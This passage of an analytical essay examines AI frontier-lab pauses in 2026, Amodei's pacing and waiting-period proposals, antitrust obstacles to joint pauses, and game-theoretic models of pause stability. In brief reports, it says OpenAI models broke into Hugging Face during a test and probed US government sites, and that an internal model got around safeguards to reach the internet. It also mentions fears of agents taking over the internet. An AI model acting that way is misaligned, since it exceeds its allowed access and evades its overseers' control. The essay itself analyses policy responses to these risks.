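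Amodei says this strategy also works for a company that isn't in first place, though less powerfully, because a leader has more influence over the rest of the industry. The strategy therefore depends much less on how long leads last. But Mowshowitz argues that if a company can set an example from second place, it has less reason to race for first. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low to justify the race, so persuading other companies to match them wouldn't help enough. He wonders, too, whether some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the companies they turn down.

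Setting an example probably works best for practices that take little time or money or that help with recruitment, such as publishing test results. It is less likely to work for a six-month pause, because the companies that refuse to copy it gain the most. A company in second place can't give the industry those six months by pausing either, since the leader would carry on. Amodei's proposals now include laws to limit the speed of development, which would bind companies that don't follow an example.

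## What happens when a leader slows down

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their work in 2026 while at or near the frontier. The slowdowns were short, and rivals kept releasing models throughout. Even so, the slowdowns are the best evidence on whether a leading AI company will give up speed for safety.

### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI stopped training its models in July after some of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

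OpenAI paused training again in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company made the decision hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the pause instead to an internal model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only once it had more safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

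Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would postpone pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied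 by January, and that it is moving more than 100 extra staff to safety and security work.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Training | Under three months |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | No end date given |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, later model in November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next models | At least six weeks |
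| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |

Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company will give up lead time for safety without being forced to, because the delay was a precaution and the pauses were reactions to incidents. However, the delay had only just begun in early December.

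### How much of a lead six weeks uses up

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The record supports him. Rivals took between 14 and 96 days to pass each of the six leading models released from November 2025 to April 2026, and three of those leads lasted less than six weeks.

The delay is much smaller than the lag of Chinese developers, which has averaged seven months. With the gap model's illustrative values, if a leader 3.9 months ahead stopped all research for six weeks, its lead would shrink to about 2.5 months of progress. The leader would then regain half of the loss in about six months at full speed. Postponing one pretraining run slows progress less than stopping all research, so the real loss is probably smaller.

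Outsiders may never be able to measure the effect of a six-week slowdown. At the recent rate, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the uncertainty around a single model's score is about six points. A pretraining delay also doesn't affect releases until months later.

It is just as hard to see how far OpenAI's pauses set it back. On 23 October, four weeks after the second pause began, GPT-6 Astra was still level with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of the index, but OpenAI had finished Astra before the pause. Three days later OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, ten days after Anthropic's internal model had found its own, so the pause had evidently not left OpenAI far behind in mathematics.

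Rivals advanced in the meantime. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Constantin notes that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. So one of Anthropic's closest rivals was advancing faster because of the practice that Amodei wants to slow down.

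Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected slowing down for six weeks to be costly.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

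He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. That extra time would be at least eight times as long as Anthropic's delay.

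His September plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

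Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The evaluators matter to the later steps because companies are unlikely to hold back unless they can check that rivals are doing the same.

According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, backed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Support for pacing can mean different things. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who signed a public letter supporting pacing, as saying that he and most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

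### The proposed speed limit

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a federal law, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models and could block both training and release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
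- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

The newest idea is a waiting period, which Amodei proposes as a way to distinguish routine uses of AI models from dangerous ones. He points out that AI companies have long used models for tasks such as filtering data, but that a model that built its own successor without human understanding would be dangerous. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

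Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that Anthropic's own 14-day wait would gain at most 84 days over six generations of models, which he considers hopelessly little. By the same method, the legal version of the wait would gain 12 to 18 months.

Both figures assume that capability research stops during the wait, but researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one, a 14-day wait delays progress by about five days and a 90-day wait by about 30. Over six generations, the voluntary wait would then delay development by about four weeks in total, and the longest proposed legal wait by about six months. The delay is longer if each new model speeds up research more, so waiting slows development most when AI is improving itself quickly.

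OpenAI replied within hours on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes its proposal for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." OpenAI also wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and people become more capable.

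The companies agree that safeguards should come before each increase in capability. OpenAI's other principle limits how far AI gets ahead of people, while Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly AI is used to build more AI. Downes thinks OpenAI's proposal amounts to having no limits, which is probably too harsh. But a limit that can rise restrains a company only if someone else decides when to raise it.

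### Why not slow down alone?

Anthropic could adopt a 90-day wait immediately. Häggström argues that it should go further and stop, because a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. His side calls this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it against an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

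The usual objection to a unilateral pause is that it gains very little time. If the leader stops, the frontier still advances when the second company reaches the next level of capability, so the delay is roughly the length of the leader's lead. Recent leads suggest a delay of two weeks to three months. Anthropic, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), said that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It also warned that letting the least cautious developers catch up could make everyone less safe.

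This reply mostly leaves out the second half of the SURA proposal, the argument that a company giving up first place, and perhaps much of its value, would attract enormous attention and might persuade governments to act. Nobody knows how large that effect would be. In November, Amodei also gave reasons for rejecting a full stop that don't depend on competitors. He thinks AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely.

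If one company pausing alone does little, companies need to agree to pause together, which may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

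Even a court that weighed benefits and harms might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies design it. Researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that anyone else will stop. Separate contracts with a common auditor carry more risk. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most, and the features that would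 make it work, such as verification and penalties, are also evidence that the agreement exists.

OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down in 2026 without conspiring with each other because each decided for itself. Amodei's move towards legislation makes sense because a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at certain thresholds would also let companies stop without conspiring. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution, but in June he thought Congress was unlikely to adopt one soon.

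### The argument from computing power

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could still slow down without losing its main advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than its research lead of a few months. Pacing here means doing frontier research below full speed, for instance by capping the computing power that companies use for it, while still deploying AI widely.

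He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This matches Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. The American company could therefore match its counterpart's research speed with 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used 57% for research, its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow.

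The leftover computing power could also run more AI systems in the economy and the military. If China spent half of its computing power on research and one American company matched that, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else. The ratio would still be 15 if three American companies each matched China's research.

Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow a company much. Failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. Pacing also gives companies time to improve their security, and a research lead is worth little if China can steal it. The claim about speed is plausible but rests mainly on one company's setbacks in a single summer.

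He raises three objections, and his figures help show how serious each one is:

- **China might pool its computing power while American companies could not.** If the largest American company had a quarter of America's computing power, its advantage over a single Chinese project would be 2.25 to 1, and its research would be 1.5 times as fast. It could still slow down, but by less.
- **Export controls on chips might fail while the United States was slowing down.** This is probably the most serious objection, because the whole argument depends on the ratio of computing power.
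- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** It would be more likely to do so if Chinese developers had strong systems that outsiders hadn't seen. More computing power would help it to recover, unless the rival had already used its temporary lead to do lasting damage.

### How long could a country halt?

In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind and closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion takes 12 months to catch a leading country that has stopped completely.

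How much longer than the lag a halt can last depends on $u$, the follower's gains from copying divided by its gains from its own research at the moment of the halt:

$$\frac{\text{catch-up time}}{\text{calendar lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

The ratio is 1 if the follower copies nothing, about 1.4 if copying and research contribute equally, and 2 if copying contributes about four times as much as research. Gan took the 12-month figure from a judgement by the AI Futures Project and calculated that it implies 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. Nobody has shown that Chinese developers get four fifths of their progress from American ones.

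The equation also suggests that the model's 12-month figure does not apply to rivalry between American companies. These companies have similar resources and do most of their own research, so their ratio is probably close to 1, and a company three months ahead could stop for little more than three months.

Slowing down is much easier than stopping in Gan's model. The leader normally spends half of its computing power on capability research, but it could cut that to under 1% without being overtaken. This depends on Gan's assumption that the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. With Parrack's figures, the follower's research would be about 53% as fast, and the leader would need to spend about 14% of its computing power on research. That would still be a large slowdown, but how far the leader can slow down depends heavily on the follower's relative research speed, which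 nobody has measured.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan mainly studies a joint pause by two countries. Both gain if both comply, but each would gain more by secretly continuing while the other waits. In his example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught and 1.0 if both race. A country caught in time also gets 1.0, because the other one restarts. A country therefore expects no gain from cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least $(3.2 - 2.5)/(3.2 - 1.0)$, or about 32%.

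During a pause, inspectors have to find a secret programme before the follower catches up, and they have less time to do this the longer the pause lasts. The capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding computing power, so a follower that cheats later can close the gap faster. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive as the pause continues, but each country will pay for them only up to what it gains from the agreement.

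| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed | Most a country would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The last two columns show how many times a month inspectors would be expected to discover a secret programme. The two figures meet after 18.9 months, and from then on the agreement no longer holds. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes it impossible from the start. If both countries verifiably do the same safety research during the pause, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

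Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative, so the dates are only examples. Gan's more general result is that a long pause needs cheaper inspections or limits on new computing power. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause for five years from 2035.

The estimated benefit of pausing also depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country reaches the most advanced level, for example because it can then defend against the other's AI. On that assumption, the model puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone halts for 12 months, and 27% if both do. After a 24-month joint pause, the risk is 7% on the same assumption, but 79% if the follower's programme stays dangerous until it reaches that level too.

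### Does slowing down help China?

Critics of pacing think it would give away the United States' advantage. Condon reports that President Trump, who had just agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers, said the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that the two ways to win are to reach superintelligence first or to supply the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both.

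The second threat comes from open-weight models. Amodei wants tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. Leavy notes that people downloaded Alibaba's open model Qwen three billion times in six months, and he expects developing countries to come to depend on Chinese technology.

But China's lead in open models came before any pacing rules. The best American open model was also about six months behind the frontier in December, so a law that covers only companies at or near the frontier might not apply to its developer.

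The claim about superintelligence is stronger. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, and a law that delayed them by six months could use up most of that lead. He proposes slowing China as well, by tightening export controls. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to restrain China and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

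Gan's model gives the critics some support. He tests a delay before developers can use new models for research, which resembles Amodei's waiting period. If the follower keeps racing, the delay lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The delay slows the leader most near the end of the race, when AI is speeding up research the most, so the follower can catch up at a very high level of capability with worse safety practices. The result depends on assumed numbers, but it suggests that a waiting period would work better if China adopted one too.

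### When the follower should pause

Most proposals ask the leader to slow down first. Another argument is that a developer with almost no chance of winning should go first. If it keeps racing, it pressures the leader to cut corners. If it stops and can prove it, the leader has more room to be careful.

The notation of the race models makes the condition precise. Suppose the follower's chance of winning is $p$, and its racing raises the chance of disaster from $d_0$ to $d_1$. If the outcomes are valued as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with $e$ for enmity, pausing is better for the follower when

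$$(1-e)(d_1 - d_0) > p\,e$$

If racing raises the risk from 20% to 40%, a follower with a 5% chance of winning should pause unless enmity is above 0.8. If its chance of winning is 20%, that threshold falls to 0.5.

A leader that slows down has to use the time well. It will slow down only if it believes that the follower has really stopped and that it could restart its own work before being overtaken. If there are several followers, they may all have to pause, because even one that keeps going puts the leader under pressure again.

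Few developers meet these conditions today. The American companies overtake one another so often that none of them can regard its position as hopeless. Developers with much less computing power are closer to meeting the conditions, but they can make good money from the second-best model, so by stopping they would give up far more than a small chance of winning. The argument would be stronger if the first developer to reach superintelligence were likely to control what happened next, and second place were worthless.

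It would be risky for a leader to race harder to make its followers' position more hopeless, because if they refused to give up, everyone would be in a faster and more dangerous race. Reducing enmity or making a pause easier to verify would also make followers more willing to stop, without that danger.
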